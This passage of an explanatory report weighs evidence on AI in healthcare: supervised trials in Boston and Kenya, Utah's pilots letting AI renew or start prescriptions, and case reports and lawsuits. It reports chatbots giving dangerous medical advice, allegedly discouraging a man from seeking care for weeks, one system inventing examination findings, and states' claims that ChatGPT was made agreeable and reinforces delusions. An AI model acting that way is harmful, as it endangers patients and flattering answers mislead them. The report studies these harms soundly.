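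Every step received a good safety rating in 93.7% of the guided conversations and 96.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A conversation fell short if even one step was rated neutral, so the remaining conversations were not necessarily dangerous. But the clinicians reviewed only conversations in which the user had completed the preparation, and 42% ended before that. If some people gave up because the chatbot was doing badly, the ratings are too high.

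After the guided conversations, 73.8% of users who answered a survey felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the minimal chatbot. But the users' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. This supports one premise of the safety argument, that patients cannot judge whether an answer is sound.

Only 59 people reported back after seeing a clinician. Among them, 72% of the guided users and 69% of the others had raised the topics they had prepared. These groups are too small to show whether the better preparation made a difference at the appointment. Everyone in the trial used some kind of chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether preparing with one is better than writing a list on paper.

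### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest study in this group tested an AI that assisted clinicians and did not interact with patients. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and are not doctors, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

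AI Consult reads the record while the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but can then ignore it.

From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in 15 clinics access to the tool. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians reviewed notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

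These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49% with AI support. The reviewers saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. When two reviewers assessed the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work there.

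The tool's effect depended on how the clinics used it. At first, clinicians who could see its alerts left serious problems unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as those who could not. After Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues, the rate fell to about 20%.

Korom and colleagues found no significant effect on patients. When Penda called them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but more than 60% of patients did not answer.

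A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), followed patients more closely. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts then decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

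Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the trial did not establish a small one. As in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

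One reason may be that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Another is that clinicians often did not take good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases, most of which must have involved good advice. Physicians in the NOHARM study also left out useful suggestions.

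Six patients in the trial died and 27 went into hospital, and an independent review did not attribute any of these events to the tool. But the trial was not designed to detect rare harms. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting even a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

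The tool may still matter a great deal to individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound when she listened to an infant's heart with a stethoscope. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A parent at home would have had no stethoscope, and so could not have told a chatbot about the sound.

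### Why good results under supervision do not carry over

When a clinician catches an AI's errors, patients are safer than they would be with the AI alone. As an invented example, if an AI gave dangerous advice in 2% of consultations and clinicians caught 95% of it, 1 patient in 1,000 would be left with dangerous advice, compared with 1 in 50 if the AI worked alone. A study that measured only patient outcomes would not show this difference while clinicians were still involved.

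The clinicians also did work that an unsupervised AI would have to do itself. In Boston, triage staff removed the emergencies before patients began talking to AMIE. In Kenya, a trained person took the history, measured vital signs, examined the patient and wrote the notes that AI Consult received. Participants in the Oxford experiment, by contrast, often left important facts out of their first message even though they had them in writing.

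Patients may behave differently when they know a physician is watching. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this made patients less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a language model to give less safe advice. Patients also knew they would see a doctor within days, so they had little reason to act on AMIE's suggestions straight away.

The results for AMIE are discouraging for the idea of replacing a supervisor with an AI that hands over the cases it is unsure about. AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was heading towards the right diagnosis, and it was no more accurate when it was more confident. An AI like this would hand over some easy cases and keep some that it had got wrong.

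Supervised studies can also make an AI look worse than it is. AI Consult might have helped more patients if clinicians had followed more of its good advice, and AMIE might have written more practical plans with access to medical records. Some of the disappointing results may therefore be due to the clinicians. But removing the clinicians would also remove their examinations and their chance to reject bad advice, and none of these studies measured the net effect.

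### Why researchers still start with supervision

Brodeur and colleagues call their study "a necessary step", with good reason. Supervision lets researchers observe an AI with real patients at little risk to those patients. Real patients also cause problems that actors do not. In Boston, some patients wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. Fewer than half felt that AMIE was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential, a worse result than in earlier tests with actors. In Kenya, researchers learned only from live use that clinicians were ignoring the alerts.

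Google plans to scale up its studies in stages. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a randomised trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. The trial will compare Google's AI with standard practice in online consultations, which would provide the comparison group that the AMIE study lacked. Google does not appear to have published results yet.

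Brodeur and colleagues expect such studies to identify which kinds of cases an AI could manage while a doctor monitors from a distance instead of approving each decision. Shah and colleagues are more cautious after seeing their system invent examination findings. They think the safest way forward is for AI to support a doctor and patient who are already working together.

The Boston and Kenyan teams both kept some of an AI's output hidden, a method that could help to show whether an AI is safe alone. In Boston, AMIE wrote management plans that nobody saw. In the first Kenyan study, AI Consult ran silently during the visits of clinicians who had no access to it, and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Researchers could do the same with thousands of unscreened patients, including those with emergencies, and compare the AI's hidden decisions with what turned out to be wrong with each patient.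 Patients would face no added risk from the AI's mistakes, but the researchers would still not learn how people act on its advice when no doctor is there.

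## Services that prescribe or treat without a clinician

Some services in Utah are designed to work without a doctor. One AI system renews prescriptions, and another diagnoses acne and chooses the treatment. This is the most complete of the four degrees of replacement. The results published so far come from a stage in which doctors approved every order, much as physicians watched every AMIE conversation in Boston. There is almost no evidence yet on how safely these services work alone.

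### How Utah sets its own rules aside

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to suspend a state rule for one company while the company tests an AI product. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the limits of these agreements. The agency that regulates the industry, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign each one. An agreement covers one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months, with extensions possible, and the office can end it at any time. An agreement does not mean the state has approved the product, and it cannot waive federal law.

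The first medical agreement, signed in October 2025, was with Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. The service launched in January 2026. The agreement's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The licensing division promised not to act against the company for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal.

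A licensed physician's name still appears on every prescription. The office's FAQ describes that physician as responsible and the usual licensing standards as unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the division also promised not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. An injured patient can still sue, and the office now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

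### What Doctronic's AI may renew

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests needed to monitor the treatment. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

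The AI must refer a case to one of Doctronic's physicians if the answers conflict, if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient may have a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

The agreement has three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must also report to the state every month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or injuries it knows of.

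The first phase was originally to last for 250 patients. By the rule of three, even if none of those cases had a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. If blood thinners count as a separate group, as they do in the agreement's drug list, physicians will check 250 blood thinner renewals before the AI renews any alone.

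The case for the service is stronger because the usual alternative is less than a full consultation. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks about side effects and interactions every time might be more thorough than current practice. Other patients run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment, and the company noted that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Nobody in the pilot has measured how often ordinary renewals are inappropriate, so it is unclear how well the AI must perform to improve on them.

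### The dispute with the medical board

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it had launched. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared. They added that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

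The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

The list also includes ibuprofen. If the tired man with low iron got his by prescription, the AI could renew it. The chatbot would ask about side effects, but he has no pain and has noticed no stomach problems. It might escalate his case if he mentioned getting out of breath on the stairs. A doctor who saw him about the renewal could notice that he looked pale and order a blood test. A doctor who approved the refill without seeing him would do no better than the AI, and possibly worse.

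The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent a day later, officials said that a physician was still approving every renewal and that many of the safeguards came from a review by several medical professionals before launch. They also objected that the board members had acted outside a public meeting, and said that the board's role is advisory. In Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle similarly said that physicians oversee every prescription in the first phase and remain involved afterwards.

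The reply answered the board's worry about the first phase, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made this objection in a May letter to the state, warning that human review would become occasional. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, opposed any renewal that a physician does not review at the time.

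The board did gain some influence. It set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals before approval. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. In May the office examined whether to require the AI to have access to a patient's existing health record, a question raised in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office later told the board that it had improved the requirements on records and continuity of care.

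### What the first results show

Doctronic's evidence before launch was a study of diagnosis that did not test refills. Company scientists had compared its AI with doctors on 500 telehealth consultations and found that the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of them. Nobody outside the company had reviewed the paper. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

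In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI escalated the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. So in about 6.5% of all requests, or one in 15, the AI recommended renewal and the reviewing physician disagreed.

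Many of these disagreements may not have been dangerous. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials wrote that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and that the disagreements generally posed mild risk. The head of the AI office, Zach Boyd, thinks the system has been too cautious, often escalating uncontroversial cases. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also knew what the AI had recommended, which may have swayed them, as CORA's answers swayed the doctors in the dermatology study. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

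Agreement between the AI and a physician is also a limited measure, because if both read the same answers from the patient, both can miss a problem that the patient did not mention. The American College of Physicians said in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. A better test would follow patients for months and compare their bleeding, hospital admissions and missed doses with those of patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

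In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures to later phases. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned round-the-clock service, support in several languages and convenience.

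In July, physicians were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to automated refills soon. The 12-month agreement expired in October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision from the office.

### The other pilots, and an AI that starts treatment

A second company, Legion Health, has an agreement to renew psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Its AI must escalate any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce gives minimum agreement rates for this pilot of over 98% in the first phase and over 99% in the second. Doctronic's proposal lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would not have met Legion's minimums, although the two services handle different drugs.

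In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for adult women. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The third pilot, by Nolla Health, goes further than the refill services because its AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment. That pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

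TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes an acne treatment app that costs $4.99 a month. Patients scan their face and enter their medical history, then the AI scores the severity of their acne and picks from eight approved creams and other topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a condition that makes the drugs unsafe. Patients can ask for a free video consultation with a physician at any hour.

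The headlines about prescribing without human oversight refer to the later stages of this pilot. The table compares the three services. It takes Nolla's stages from the state's FAQ because news reports differ on how often physicians will review its prescriptions.

| Service | What the AI may do | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | A physician approves each renewal | Physicians review every renewal afterwards | 5–10% checked monthly |
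| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | A physician approves each renewal | Physicians review every renewal afterwards | Random sample checked monthly |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and start topical treatment | Two physicians approve each prescription | Physicians review prescriptions weekly | At least 10% checked monthly |

Nolla can apply to leave the first stage only if its AI agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses none of the conditions that should block a prescription, across hundreds of cases. ASCO AI in Oncology and TechSpot both report that the stage covers 100 patients or prescriptions, which seems too few to meet the requirement for hundreds of cases. After a severe injury or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians must go back to approving every prescription. Nolla must also send monthly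 safety summaries and quarterly reports on complaints, escalations and agreement rates.

The only result so far comes from Nolla itself, which says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, told reporters that the eight drugs can cause only local irritation or dryness. If so, acne is a sensible place to start, since a wrong prescription should do little damage and patients may wait weeks to see a dermatologist. But if the drugs carry so little risk, a year without serious harm would be weak evidence for letting an AI start patients on a blood pressure drug. A dermatologist looking at a patient's acne might also notice a suspicious mole, which Nolla's AI has no authority to diagnose.

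Other states are likely to follow Utah. Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services. Utah officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

### DERM, a narrower system with a stricter test

British hospitals use DERM, an AI made by the London company Skin Analytics, to assess skin lesions that family doctors have referred as possible cancer. A health worker photographs the lesion through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it. If DERM classes the lesion as harmless, some hospitals let the patient go home without a dermatologist looking at the images.

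DERM had to meet a much higher standard than Utah's services because a mistake could mean a missed melanoma. It is a regulated medical device, so its maker needed clinical evidence of its accuracy. In a study published in 2019, researchers tested an early version on images from 514 patients at UK hospitals and checked its answers on suspicious lesions against biopsy results. In 2025 DERM was certified for autonomous use in the European Union as a Class III device, the highest risk class, which requires an independent body to examine the clinical evidence.

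In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology, recommended DERM only for a three-year period while hospitals gather more evidence. NICE wanted to know how DERM compares with dermatologists who assess images remotely, whether it reduces their workload, and how well it works on black and brown skin, for which there was little data.

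DERM's task is also easier to test than most chatbot tasks. A biopsy can show whether DERM was right, whereas Doctronic's AI has so far been judged by whether a doctor agreed with it. DERM does not rely on the patient to describe the problem or take the photograph, and a family doctor has already found the lesion worrying before DERM assesses it. Its record is good evidence that an AI can safely take over one narrow decision, but not that a chatbot can take over the consultation before it.

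### Why a consumer health assistant can avoid the same test

In the US, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software, such as general wellness apps and certain tools that advise health professionals. The exclusion for advice tools does not cover software that advises patients, so a company that sold the public a chatbot for diagnosing chest pain would probably need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

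OpenAI and Microsoft have avoided making that claim for their assistants. British and EU device rules also depend on the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising. A product meant only to provide general health information can fall outside these rules. A company that offered the same software in the EU to guide decisions about diagnosis or treatment would usually need an independent body to assess it first.

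The rule that a product's regulatory status depends on its maker's intent has a sensible purpose. Without it, regulators might have to approve medical encyclopaedias and search engines, whose makers cannot control what readers do with them. But the risk depends on how people use the product. A woman with a sudden headache runs the same risk from bad advice whether the company calls it information or diagnosis.

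A disclaimer does not fully protect a company. American regulators can infer a product's intended use from its advertising and design, and British guidance rejects disclaimers that contradict medical claims made elsewhere. A regulator could examine material such as the sample questions on Microsoft's help page for Copilot Health, but may not. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Perrone describes the agency's approach as hands-off. For now, people who believe a chatbot harmed them may have to rely on lawsuits.

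It is also unclear whether Utah's services need FDA authorisation. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same problem with ASCO AI in Oncology about Nolla, the acne app. A state can waive its own licensing rules, but if the app is a medical device, federal law may require the FDA to review it before anyone uses it. The teams in the federal ADVOCATE programme, by contrast, are expected to obtain FDA authorisation for their heart care agent.

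Doctronic's agreement with the state covers only one of its two services. When its AI renews a prescription for a cholesterol drug, the company has to log the decision, report to the state each month and offer the patient a physician. None of those protections apply when someone asks its free chatbot about chest pain. The chatbot had already handled more than 14 million conversations when the company applied to join the pilot.

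## Case reports and lawsuits

Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, must tell the state about any resulting injury it knows of. No comparable US rule seems to cover general AI assistants. Most of what we know about injuries therefore comes from doctors' reports on single patients and from lawsuits by patients or their families. These accounts are good evidence that a chatbot's answer can contribute to serious harm, but they cannot show how often it does.

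### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He said he took no medicines or supplements. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride, one of the two components of table salt. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the doctors detained him and gave him an antipsychotic.

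With help from poison control specialists, they worked out that he had bromism, or poisoning by bromide, a chemical relative of chloride. Bromide was common in sedatives until US regulators removed it between 1975 and 1989. The high chloride reading was false, because the laboratory's test can register bromide as chloride. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3 mg).

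As he recovered, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy, but could find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after he left he was still well without the antipsychotic.

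The patient's doctors diagnosed the poisoning, but they have only his account of ChatGPT's part in it because they never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and suspect that it had suggested replacing chloride with bromide for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. It also did not ask why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would have done.

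The man had already looked elsewhere and found nothing about replacing chloride, which makes it more likely that ChatGPT gave him the idea. But he was also distilling his own water and eating so restrictively that he lacked several vitamins, so he might have harmed himself in some other way. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

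### A day's delay after a warning of stroke

In a second case, the doctors had a record of the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who began having spells of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. He phoned the doctor who had performed the procedure. The doctor called the symptoms harmless after-effects, but told him to contact a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back.

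The symptoms came back. The man already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation. Its answer was that this was possible and usually soon went away, but that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home, and about 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance.

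The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a full stroke. The delay put him in danger but apparently did not injure him. Scans showed no lasting damage, his remaining symptoms disappeared within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit, and after two days he went home on different drugs.

The title's phrase "caused by ChatGPT" overstates the evidence. ChatGPT's reassurance resembled what the doctor had already told the man, and he did not mention in his question his double vision, his heart condition or that the problem had returned. When Saenger and colleagues entered a version that asked whether this could be a stroke, they got advice not to delay seeking care. Still, the man's doctor had correctly told him to get help if the symptoms recurred, and he set that instruction aside after reading ChatGPT's answer.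 He later called the answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible".

A press account, Futurism's *License to Kill*, describes a longer delay, but in much less detail. Tierney, a seriously ill father, says that ChatGPT "probably delayed me getting serious attention". He adds that its explanation was statistically likely but happened to be wrong for him. That he lost time is his own judgement rather than a medical finding, though he may well be right.

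### What patients, families and states allege

The most serious claim of a missed emergency is in a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed against OpenAI on 22 July 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). He alleges that for six weeks ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, attributed his symptoms of blood clots in the lungs to something else. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law also say, in *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, that it coached him not to go to hospital and appealed to his religious beliefs. He nearly died, and says he also lost his career and his home.

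Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that he wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors consider it safe. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care", and that it is too simple to assume chatbots fully explain people's medical decisions.

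If the conversations match the complaint, this was a worse failure than the one in the Swiss case. ChatGPT gave the man in that case a single vague answer to a vague question, whereas Winters describes weeks of advice against seeking care, with many chances to correct it. But OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so even if Winters proves everything he alleges, his case will be weak evidence of how safe ChatGPT Health is now.

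The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose in 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, according to Deseret News (2026). They also allege that it advised him to take Xanax for nausea caused by a high dose of kratom, according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*. He died from a combination of kratom, Xanax and alcohol. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

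Nelson was asking about drug doses and, as far as these reports show, not about an illness. A fair comparison might therefore be with a pharmacist, an online forum or no advice at all, rather than with a specialist.

On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. OpenAI's response concerned children more than medical advice. The company said that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and keeps adding safeguards, but that no system can be perfect.

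The eight states are relying on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). A court might therefore decide mainly whether OpenAI misled people about safety, without working out how any one patient would have fared with a doctor. The private suits may reveal more about individual injuries, because each side can demand the other's records. A trial could reveal the full conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case never had, but the public may never see them if the parties settle.

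### What patient-safety organisations have recorded

ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates medical safety problems, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. In one test, ECRI staff asked a chatbot whether they could place an electrode used in electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the position, which could burn a patient.

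According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI ranks hazards by how urgent it considers them, not by how many incidents they have caused or how severe those were. The top ranking therefore does not mean that chatbots injure more patients than anything else on the list. ECRI does consult incident reports and investigations when it compiles the list, but its announcement gives no number of people hurt by chatbots. Its tests also left out ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence. A surgical team would ask the electrode question, so it reveals little about patients at home.

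The dilemma of using AI in diagnosis is first on ECRI's separate list of patient-safety concerns for 2026, and reduced access to healthcare in rural areas is second.

Other warnings also rely on tests. The review article *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues in which experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to incomplete questions to be correct. The review treats this only as evidence of potential harm because the experiment did not measure how often anyone received a wrong diagnosis or late treatment.

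### Patients whom AI sent to hospital

Doctors have also published cases in which AI probably helped. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a Japanese man in his early sixties who had discomfort in his chest and neck, pain in his lower teeth and a cold sweat. He thought it was a dental problem or tiredness. His pulse and blood pressure seemed fairly normal to him, and the nearby heart clinics were closed. He typed his symptoms into an AI assistant, which told him to contact the emergency services immediately and gave the same answer when he asked again.

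A patient's family called for help 11 minutes after his symptoms began. He was having a heart attack. One coronary artery was 99% blocked, and doctors reopened it within two hours of the first symptoms.

Alami, Soboh and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a First Responder in Adolescent Testicular Torsion*, report a similar case from Nablus in the West Bank. A 15-year-old boy, alone at home, had sudden severe pain in one testicle and did not want to bother his family. ChatGPT told him to call an adult at once. He reached hospital in about two hours. Surgeons found that the testicle had twisted and cut off its blood supply, and they were able to save it. Surgeons can save the testicle in over 90% of cases within six hours, but in fewer than 10% after a day.

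Neither report can show what would have happened without the AI. Alami and colleagues cite figures suggesting that about 73% of boys with this condition reach hospital within six hours, so the boy might well have arrived in time anyway. The Japanese man's symptoms were typical of a heart attack, and a web search might have alarmed him just as quickly. Ikeda and colleagues do not name the assistant he used, so nobody can repeat the test on the same model. But both patients were hesitating and acted soon after they read a plain instruction. The evidence that AI prompted them to act is roughly as convincing as the evidence that ChatGPT kept the Swiss man at home.

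Claims that AI found what doctors had missed are harder to check. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes how one author's elderly father developed a severe itchy rash when the first available dermatology appointment was months away. The author gave three chatbots his father's medical notes, blood results and photographs. They suggested a link to his father's chronic kidney disease, and the author drew up a plan that included a new diet, moisturiser and steroid cream. Steroid creams can relieve many kinds of itching, so even if the cream worked, that would not prove the diagnosis was right. Few patients have a relative who could put together such a complete record.

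A better test is to give a model old records and see whether it would have reached the diagnosis sooner. *Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations* did this with six older patients in Hong Kong whose diagnoses had taken more than a month. The researchers gave GPT-4 each patient's history as it stood at admission, a week later and just before the final diagnosis. Using records avoids relying on a patient's memory, but the researchers chose only patients whose doctors had been slow to diagnose them, so the test cannot show how often GPT-4 would have misled doctors who were already pursuing the right diagnosis.

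### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Doctors publish cases that are unusual or instructive. A case of bromism is rare enough to be published, but a man who treats a chest infection as a cold for a week is not, although that kind of delay may be far more common. If someone dies at home after an assistant reassures them, nobody else may know about the conversation. Needless trips to hospital are also unlikely to appear in journals, so an assistant that sent everybody to an emergency department would look good in case reports, with many rescues and no missed heart attacks.

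A handful of published cases is consistent with almost any rate of harm, because so many people use AI assistants. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If its advice seriously hurt one in a million of them, a hypothetical rate, that would be 300 people a week and over 15,000 a year. Nearly all of those injuries could go unrecorded. The true number could also be much smaller, and the number of people helped is just as uncertain.

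To produce a rate, a reporting system would first need enough detail to judge each case.

| What to record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | What the patient asked and what the AI answered |
| The product, model version and date | Whether the fault may still exist |
| What the patient did next, and when | Whether the patient followed the advice |
| What the patient had planned to do otherwise | Whether the AI replaced a doctor, a web search or nothing |
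| The diagnosis and outcome, from medical records | Whether the delay or treatment did any damage |
| An independent clinical review | Whether the advice probably contributed |

Comparing injuries between AI assistants also requires knowing how many people asked each one about similar symptoms, which only the companies can count. If one assistant had fifty confirmed injuries and another had ten, but the first had handled ten times as many such conversations, its injury rate would be half that of the second.

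Even then, the system would depend on people coming forward. Hospitals could partly avoid this by asking every patient who arrives with a particular emergency, such as a clot in the lungs, whether they had consulted an AI, what it advised and how long they waited. This would identify patients who sought care because of the AI's advice as well as those who delayed because of it, and researchers could compare waiting times between people who had used AI and people who had not. The two groups might differ in other ways, and the count would still leave out anyone who died before reaching hospital.

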